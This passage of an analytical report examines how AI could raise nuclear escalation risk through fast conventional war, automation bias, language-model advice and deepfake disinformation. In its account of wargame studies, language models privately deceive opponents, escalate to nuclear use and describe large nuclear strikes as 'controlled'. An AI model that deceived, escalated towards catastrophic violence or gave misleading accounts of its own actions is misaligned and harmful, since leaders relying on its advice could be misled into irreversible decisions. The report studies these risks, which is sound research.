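Governments have often behaved like Lin-Greenberg's teams. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States answered with a cyberattack.

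The war in Ukraine is a harder test. Early in the war, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special combat duty regime", and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration seriously worried that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons. But *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds that the new weapons used in the war have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. Russia's nuclear threats slowed American arms deliveries, and Ukraine responded by developing its own long-range drones and missiles, weapons of a kind that could reach Russian nuclear forces.

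In May 2024, a year before the attack on the bomber bases, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. This supports Kroenig and Massa, since the radar is the sort of target that Acton worries about. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia might have reacted differently if American missiles had hit the radar.

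India and Pakistan used large numbers of drones against each other in May 2025. India also struck Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The fighting ended after four days without nuclear use. This is better evidence of restraint between nuclear powers, but the conflict was very short and, as far as outsiders know, people still directed the attacks. The American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 are much less relevant, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

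### Why a short war may be safer than a long one

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conventional war that can turn nuclear even though neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over what is at stake. An accident, an officer acting alone or an attack on command systems could trigger nuclear use at any moment, so the total risk grows the longer the war lasts.

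In the model, p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, n is the rate at which fighting turns nuclear, and α sets how quickly it ends by conventional means. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so evenly matched wars last longest and carry the most nuclear risk. With illustrative rates of 0.02 a week for n and 0.05 for α, an evenly matched war lasts 4.5 weeks on average and has a 9 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts 1.7 weeks on average and the risk is 3.5 per cent.

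Adding conventional forces can thus raise or lower the nuclear risk, depending on whether it makes the sides more or less equal. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956 in about a week, even though a smaller force might have seemed more cautious.

A higher n can also raise or lower the conventional forces a defender needs to deter an attack, because it makes both sides less willing to fight. Suppose an island is worth 10 to each side, and each would lose 20 in a nuclear war and 0.6 for each week of fighting. With n at 0.02, the defender needs at least a 50 per cent chance of winning, both to be willing to fight and to put off the challenger. If n doubles, a 36 per cent chance is enough to put off the challenger, but the defender will not fight without a 64 per cent chance, so it needs more forces than before. If the challenger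 wanted the island much more, the defender could need a higher chance of winning to put off the challenger than to be willing to fight, and doubling n would then reduce the forces it needs. Overall, Schram finds that a higher n leads to fewer wars.

Automation could affect both the length of a war and the weekly risk. Schram expects n to be higher when states automate or decentralise launch decisions, or fight near important nuclear sites. Autonomous weapons might shorten a war if only one side had good ones, and prolong it if both did. Schram leaves for later research the case that matters most here, in which fast decisions or a large opening strike would themselves raise the nuclear risk. In the example above, if the stronger side could win quickly only by blinding its enemy, and this raised n from 0.02 to more than about 0.056, the short war would be more dangerous than the long one.

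Acton gives an example of how the size of a conventional force can affect what it attacks. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states, so if Russia invaded, the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command and communication sites, to give reinforcements time to arrive. A larger NATO force in the region would provoke Russia in peacetime but reduce the need for those strikes in a war.

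One could reply that a rapid defeat by drones would not be a new kind of problem, because nuclear planners have always expected to lose conventional battles quickly. For much of the Cold War, a Soviet invasion could have overrun West Berlin, and NATO relied on the risk of nuclear war to prevent it. RAND researchers working for the US Air Force similarly found that a single technology is typically an enabler of deterrence failure rather than its main cause, though they saw the greatest risk where several technologies work together.

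The reply is convincing about the loss of territory. NATO could plan for the fall of West Berlin because everyone would have known what had happened and who had done it. But if several radars and satellite links failed within a minute, officers would first have to work out whether they had been attacked, and then whether the attack was meant to help win the conventional war or to disable their nuclear forces.

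## Machine advice to leaders under time pressure

If several radars and satellite links fail within a minute, leaders will want to know why, and software may be the only thing that can sort through all the evidence before they have to decide. The software can then influence a nuclear decision even if it has no authority to launch weapons.

### Why haste makes people rely on machines

Relying on a machine can be sensible when time is short. In an invented example, an AI system assesses warnings correctly 95 per cent of the time. An expert is right 97 per cent of the time with an hour to study the evidence, but only 80 per cent with five minutes. The expert should therefore defer to the system when there are only five minutes to decide.

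The hurried expert also has no chance to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine gets five assessments in 100 wrong, and an hour's review would catch four of those five. Skipping the review would raise the number of wrong assessments that reach the leader from one in 100 to five in 100.

Relying on a machine's advice in a crisis assumes that it will be as accurate as it was in tests. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system could be right every day for years, so that its users come to trust it, and then be used in a situation unlike anything in its training data.

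People also defer to machines when they have good evidence that the machines are wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid and others with only their instruments. The volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Operators in a warning centre could similarly miss a real attack that their software had not flagged, or accept a false alarm from it.

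How much people defer to AI depends partly on what they know about it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A head of government who has used a chatbot and had a few briefings is probably closer to those who knew a little than to the experts.

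Horowitz expects armed forces to overrate each new system at first, and thinks a "trust gap" may follow, in which the system works better than its users believe. An officer who distrusts a good warning system may miss a real attack.

Haste changes how people think as well as how much they check. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, Horowitz argues that speed pushes leaders towards intuition. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first few days, and the American government had time to reject them. If leaders see an AI summary first, they could fix on its interpretation.

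More information does not solve this problem. By Blair's timetable for a missile attack, an American president has about seven minutes to decide, which is enough time to read 14 short reports at 30 seconds each. If software produces 140 reports, a person or a program has to choose which 14 the president sees, and that choice is a form of advice.

There is also no time to examine the reasoning behind each report. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing in Washington where critics raised this concern about conventional war. Singer reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams can share the work of such a campaign, but a president's decision can't be divided that way.

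Real warning crews have often been more sceptical than Skitka's volunteers, as in the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. But those crews could check the computer's output against other sensors, which a leader who receives a single finished assessment cannot do.

### Accurate information and bad decisions

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that AI could contribute to a disaster without making a mistake. They start with weaknesses in human judgement that machines could make worse. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can register as a statistic. Another is narrow attention. A leader trying to save troops or stop an attack can easily overlook famine, climate effects and the collapse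 of health care after a nuclear war.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) takes its main evidence from experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner and prevent any further deaths of American troops. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million, a drop of only four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths.

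The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

This is good evidence that how options are listed can change what people choose, though the participants were not leaders and no machine advised them. Agahi expects AI to affect how warning systems present information as well as how they process it. If software listed a strike that would kill 2 million people beside one that would kill 100,000, a leader might accept the smaller strike more readily than if it were the only option, even if both estimates were correct. The same list could also make the leader less willing to choose the larger strike.

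Slovic and Lin think AI adds pressure because warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving but cannot determine why, so a worried official has to interpret the movement. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists several biases that could affect the official's answer, including overconfidence and the "illusion of validity" (unwarranted confidence in one's own judgement). According to the paper, authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on such biases.

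### Language models in charge of a nuclear crisis

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could write some of the assessments that leaders read. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how such models reason about nuclear war by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

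The two states loosely resembled Cold War rivals. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader took risks. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis driven by fear of a first strike.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The ladder of 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender (−95) to full strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models received descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and informed only the side whose action had changed. Such accidents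 occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
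| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent represents one case. Payne also counts a model as having crossed the tactical threshold if it chose any option at that level or higher, and some of the higher options are threats. A model that went straight from an alert to a strategic threat would therefore count even if it had not fired a weapon.

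Still, in about 650 decisions, the models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting position, which they selected 45 times. Threats did not work well either, as the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It played in six of the nine games without a deadline, where it usually showed restraint and lost, and it crossed the tactical threshold in only one. In the 12 games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time it played. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and had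 predicted a conventional attack.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the contents of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. The deadlines also differ from the time pressure on a president, because GPT-5.2 was about to lose for good as the last turn approached but had no less time to think. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the fear of imminent defeat than about haste, but leaders who thought their state was about to lose its deterrent would feel a similar fear.

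Two of the three cases of full nuclear war occurred in the scenario about fear of a first strike. In one game, Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" on the fifth turn, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a strike, but predicted only another threat. Both cases fit Schelling's reasoning about preemption, but two cases are far too few to show that fear of a first strike was the cause.

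The models' explanations would not have been much help to a leader with only a minute to read them, and might have reassured that leader. GPT-5.2 described its large nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". In another game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, then threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn.

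### The same questions asked many times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models on single questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other states from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence or two to raise the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

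In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

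The advice depended heavily on which country the models were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference need not be a bias, since some states threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and a strategic nuclear strike was possible had less effect, raising the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

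A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. That is roughly the rate expected if a model gives its usual answer about 85 per cent of the time, and the researchers also shuffled the options and used a setting that makes answers vary. But for 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader in a hurry would probably ask only once, and would not know that asking again could produce the opposite advice.

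### What the simulations can show

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the reason is that a game offers many chances to escalate. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would have about a 28 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at some point in a 16-turn game, which is roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the gap is probably because Payne's players faced an opponent that also escalated, and because a nuclear strike could win the game outright, whereas a war between two states with secure second-strike forces might have no winner.

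Earlier studies had found that language models tend to escalate. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

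The newer models seem more deliberate. Those Payne tested usually escalated step by step, treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, and deceived their opponents. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range its actions went beyond its announcements 70 per cent of the time. However, neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested the 2024 models, so some of the difference may come from the design of the games. Developers also replace their models often, and results for one version may not apply to the next.

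A model in a simulation faces no consequences if a city is destroyed, and small changes in a prompt can affect its answers. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The simulations also put the model in a role that no government is known to have given it. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, while Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations that nobody received. Neither study gave human experts the same task for comparison or measured whether a person with a few minutes to decide would have followed the machine's advice, which matters most for nuclear risk.

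### A human decision with machine advice

Singer thinks studies like Payne's distract from more realistic dangers, because no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. There is no training data on nuclear war, and an enemy could try to manipulate the system's inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states as having promised some form of human control, though Russia's commitment is weaker than the others'.

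Singer's main argument is that political leaders who would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court judge are very unlikely to let it decide whether to start a nuclear war, or to follow its advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for a system to make nuclear decisions.

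This argument is convincing about who will give the order but less so about advice, because a leader's judgement depends on what the leader believes has happened. The Chinese software that merges readings from many sensors into one assessment makes no nuclear decisions, so a search for projects that do could easily miss it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference presentation, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards force by speeding up their decisions. Singer accepts part of this objection and expects AI, through arms races, misjudgement and faster weapons, to make human leaders more likely to start a nuclear war.

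A recent American mistake shows how machine advice can influence a decision that humans still make. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report circulated during the war with Iran had warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They stood down when officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

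The story rests on four anonymous sources, and boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war, though one source thought the incident nearly did. The story also gives Singer some support, since people checked the report and cancelled the operation. But the error still led to military preparations, even though a human had supervised the model from the start. A ship moves slowly, so officials probably had hours or days to find the mistake. If they had had only seven minutes, they might have had to act on the report without checking it.

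## Disinformation and threatening rhetoric in a nuclear crisis

The analyst whose chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship was trying to inform American commanders, but someone who wanted to mislead them could use similar software to forge a report, a satellite image or a minister's voice. Disinformation is false material spread to deceive. Material can also be dangerous without being false, and Lin (2026), in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, notes that writers on nuclear risk also worry about provocative statements, misleading facts and distractions.

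Such material could make nuclear escalation more likely in four ways.

| How it could do harm | What AI changes | What AI leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| It deceives leaders or analysts directly | Almost anyone can copy an official's voice or face cheaply | Staff can still call back on a number they know |
| It contaminates open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from public images, videos and posts | Forged images look more realistic and take little time to make | Governments can still check their own sensors and ask their own troops |
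| It inflames the public, so that backing down costs a leader more | People can make far more material and tailor it to chosen audiences | Broadcasters and politicians still give a false story much of its reach |
| It drowns out or discredits real reassurance | People have more reason to doubt genuine recordings | Leaders can still talk privately |

A false story can matter even if it doesn't persuade a leader that war is coming. In the earlier invented example, a story that raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 50 to 83 per cent. A correction would undo this only if it reached the leader in time.

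### Officials who reacted to a false threat

On the evening of 28 November 2008, soon after terrorists attacked Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Zardari's staff put him through without the usual checks, and he threatened military action. According to the newspaper Dawn, Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops towards India.

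US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night and learned that he had made no such call. Calm returned about 24 hours after the hoax. The caller had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

Even then, the correction was muddled. Leaked American cables cited in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that an Indian official told American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari, and withdrew this only on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected that the official had been confused by notes Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. A year later, Dawn reported that the caller was a militant with a mobile phone in a Karachi prison cell, which would mean that a prisoner put a nuclear state's air force on alert without any AI.

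A hoaxer could now use AI to copy a minister's voice. In mid-June 2025, somebody used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal, according to Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* (2025). Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled any of them.

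On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister supposedly threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. The first paragraph contradicted the headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), and the supposed speaker, Moshe Ya'alon, was no longer defence minister. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded with a tweet that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fake News, Real Consequences* calls a nuclear threat against Israel. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that Ya'alon had never made the statement.

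Asif's warning was a tweet, not an order to his forces. The story had been online for three days, long enough for his ministry to check it, so lack of time does not explain the mistake.

After the fighting with India in May 2025, another Pakistani minister quoted a forgery that AI had probably produced. Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister, said the *Daily Telegraph* had called Pakistan's air force "the undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force* found that the British newspaper had published no such article. A flattering forgery could encourage a government to take more risks in its next crisis, though it will not make that government fear a disarming strike.

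Nuclear specialists worry most about a fake that arrives together with a false alarm. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, argues that American nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises the feared combination as automated early warning and convincing fake videos, images and recordings. Lin describes three hypothetical crises of this general kind, which show how a deception might work, but the real cases above are better evidence of how officials behave.

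### Satellite images and borrowed footage

Early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the *Tehran Times* posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. In fact, someone had used AI to alter a Google Earth picture of an American base in Bahrain. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports how researchers exposed the fake. The image had millions of views, according to Dawn's article of the same title.

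Attacks on radars matter because the loss of warning sensors could look like the start of a disarming strike. American commanders could ask the radar's operators whether it still worked, but analysts in a third country, without that access, might have to judge from public images whether the war was spreading. They could not safely have dismissed every picture of damage, because Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and the German broadcaster DW notes that authentic satellite images showed the results.

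Open-source analysts became influential partly because they could check governments' claims independently, and forgers now exploit the public's trust in them. The Decoder describes accounts that pose as open-source analysts and post AI-generated material. It also cites critics who think that restrictions on satellite images during the war made such material harder to expose. Honest analysts can also spread false information. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How nongovernmental entities are tailoring their outreach to address nuclear escalation* warns that outside groups without full information can publish mistaken findings and add to the confusion in a crisis.

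A rumour about the port of Karachi in May 2025 shows how one false claim can look like several independent reports. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study by the British research group ISD, traced the rumour to posts on X on 8 May. A Hindu nationalist account declared that the whole port was "in ashes" after an Indian attack. Another account added footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported the attack. The next day, the port's official account announced heavy damage, but the port blamed hackers for the post.

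*Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) reports that an Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared one version of the story with a picture from a 2023 naval drill. Someone following events from abroad would have seen video, television reports, a minister's post and apparent confirmation from the port, all of them wrong. Their agreement was weak evidence, just as a second sensor adds little if it shares the first one's fault. Software that merged these reports could count ten repetitions of a rumour as ten confirmations unless it traced each report to its origin.

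India and Pakistan could both know the truth, because India knew what its navy had done and Pakistan could look at the port. This limits how far a forger can mislead the governments at war. A forger can more easily mislead their citizens, other governments, or officials who have not yet heard from their own forces.

### How long corrections took in May 2025

The most convincing deepfake during the India–Pakistan fighting appeared on 8 May and showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation told RNZ (2025) that the lip movements were nearly perfect and that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words revealed that it was fake.

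Indian newspapers, including *The Statesman*, published the supposed admission and later took their articles down, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, exposed the fake in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. An Indian fact-check, Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* (2025), followed at 1.15 p.m. on 9 May.

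X relies largely on Community Notes, corrections that its users write and rate. ISD and Khan et al. recorded how often and how quickly these notes appeared.

| False post on X | AI-generated? | Views | Time until a Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old photo of a crashed Indian jet, presented as a new loss | No | 611,300 | Within 10 minutes, but X no longer showed it by 27 May |
| Philadelphia plane crash, presented as Karachi port | No | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
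| Video of Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" | Yes | 793,300 | Less than 24 hours |
| Pakistani government montage with a clip from a video game | No | 2.4 million | More than 20 hours |
| Claim that Karachi port was in ashes | No | 2 million | None by ISD's June report |
| Most-viewed post of the Chaudhry deepfake | Yes | 824,800 | None by ISD's June report |
| Picture of a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins | Yes | 9.6 million | None when Khan and colleagues reported |

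Khan and colleagues examined 437 posts in detail and found notes on only 73 (about 17 per cent). They also found more old or unrelated footage than AI-generated material. The stadium picture had the most views in the table, but some of the recycled footage reached millions too.

Only one of these posts is known to have received a Community Note within 10 minutes. In Blair's timetable for a missile attack, an American president would have about seven minutes to decide. Leaders do not wait for Community Notes, so professional fact-checkers are a more relevant comparison. They had too much to check, and they needed hours even when the subject was a famous general. One of them, Uzair Rizvi, said in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* that "a month's worth of misinformation" had appeared within a few hours.

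The false story most closely related to nuclear weapons came after the ceasefire. Around midnight on 12 May, several prominent Indian accounts posted almost identical claims that a radiation leak had caused a medical emergency in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one account added a forged government letter. A leak could have suggested that Indian strikes had damaged Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which is what a government fears from a disarming strike. Unlike the government, a frightened public could not check Pakistan's bases for damage. The rumour might have been more dangerous four days earlier, when missiles were still being fired.

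### Public anger and the cost of backing down

Leaders who back down in public may lose support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Suppose a leader values conceding a dispute at 0.3 and a limited military strike, after accounting for its risks, at 0.2, and so concedes. If false reports of atrocities anger voters enough to lower the value of conceding from 0.3 to 0.15, the strike becomes the better choice for the leader, though not necessarily for the country.

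Voters' anger can change the leader's choice here because the two options were nearly equal without it. But nuclear war is so much worse than most concessions that anger alone would rarely make a leader prefer it. Public pressure is more likely to start or widen a conventional fight, which could then threaten nuclear forces.

Some people clearly wanted to create such pressure in 2025. The Jaipur Dialogues account told its more than 460,000 followers: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." Khan and colleagues cite an Indian analysis that concluded that people had timed false stories to push both governments into more belligerent positions. It is much harder to show that they succeeded. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, while many of the false stories were still online. False reports of victory may even have helped end the fighting, because a public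 that thinks it has won can accept a ceasefire more easily, though it may also ask why its army is stopping.

AI can make this material cheaper and much more plentiful. The *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos from two weeks of the Iran war (Thompson 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). The BBC found that such fakes, together with manipulated satellite images, had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*. Many of the people posting them may not have cared who won. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* says X pays users by how many people see their posts, so a fake image or video of a spectacular explosion can earn money.

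Public pressure can also favour restraint. Experts told York (2026), a journalist at France 24, that the main aim of Iran's online campaign was to strengthen anti-war feeling in the United States and press Trump to end the war. Such disinformation could reduce the risk of escalation, at least until the targeted government discovered it and felt it had to look tough.

To find out which effect is stronger, a researcher would need more than view counts. They would need to compare how much force people support when they have and have not seen a particular fake, and then find out whether leaders respond to the difference. The British surveys on automated nuclear threats made the first kind of comparison, but with a threat that participants were told was real.

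### Doubt about genuine messages

As forgeries become common, people have more reason to reject genuine evidence. During the Iran war, an account on X claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of crowds in Tehran was AI-generated, but PolitiFact found it was authentic.

Fake evidence of a real event can also make people doubt that the event happened. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials said it killed more than 170 people, most of them children, and preliminary investigations suggested that the United States was probably responsible. The Iranian embassy in Austria then posted a picture of a child's bloody backpack, which PolitiFact reports was AI-generated. Anyone who wanted to deny the deaths could now cite the fake picture. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that generative AI gives every side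 in a war a way to replace documented facts with lasting doubt.

In a nuclear crisis, forged videos might lead officials to doubt a real reassurance. Suppose a missile explodes by accident at its base, and a rival's president records a video to say that no attack is under way. Officials who have seen ten forged videos of that president in the past week may not find the real one very reassuring.

Forgers can also fake statements by a mediator. After India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in 2025, someone altered an old clip of Trump so that he seemed to accuse India of breaking it with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) reports that the clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook. Both governments had other ways to learn what Trump thought, but members of the public who believed the clip had a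 reason to think the war was starting again.

Denials of a false story could be hard to find even before generative AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. A Google search returned the story first, with fewer denials further down. A forger with a language model could add hundreds of differently worded versions. Rice's night-time call to Mukherjee suggests that such stories would matter less if leaders could reassure each other in private.

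### Threats from real leaders

In summer 2025, Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, argued on social media about Trump's ultimatums over Ukraine. On 31 July, Trump told Medvedev to "watch his words". The same day, Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand", the Soviet Perimeter system. On 1 August, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements "are more than just that".

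President Trump announced the submarine deployment in response to a few posts. Nobody had forged anything, and AI played no known part. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered, according to SpaceWar, and the Pentagon would not say whether any had moved, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025). Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Trump orders nuclear submarines moved after Russian 'provocative statements'* (2025) called the announcement a rhetorical escalation but not necessarily a military one, because American submarines could already strike Russia.

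On 4 August, the Kremlin played down the announcement and called for restraint in nuclear rhetoric (Shelton, 2025, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, argues that the strong American signal was useful because it helped to deter Russian nuclear threats. Russia's calm reaction is consistent with this view, but the Kremlin may instead have thought Trump was bluffing.

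The same words could have a different effect on a government that doubted it could retaliate after a first strike. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in about ten minutes, and the target cannot check whether a submarine has moved closer because its position is secret. The Kremlin replied to Trump's August 2025 announcement three days later, but a government that took such an announcement as the start of an attack might not wait that long.

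Trump had used similar language in August 2017, when he tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded" in case North Korea acted unwisely. In the closing chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book on how modern media might affect a nuclear crisis, Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke write that Trump often drove or narrated the confrontation with North Korea through his tweets. Near the height of the crisis, polls found that between 60 and 75 per cent of Americans worried about a war with North Korea within six months. The Stanley Center's summary of the discussions behind the book, also titled *Three Tweets to Midnight*, acknowledges that much remains unknown about how social media affects international conflict.

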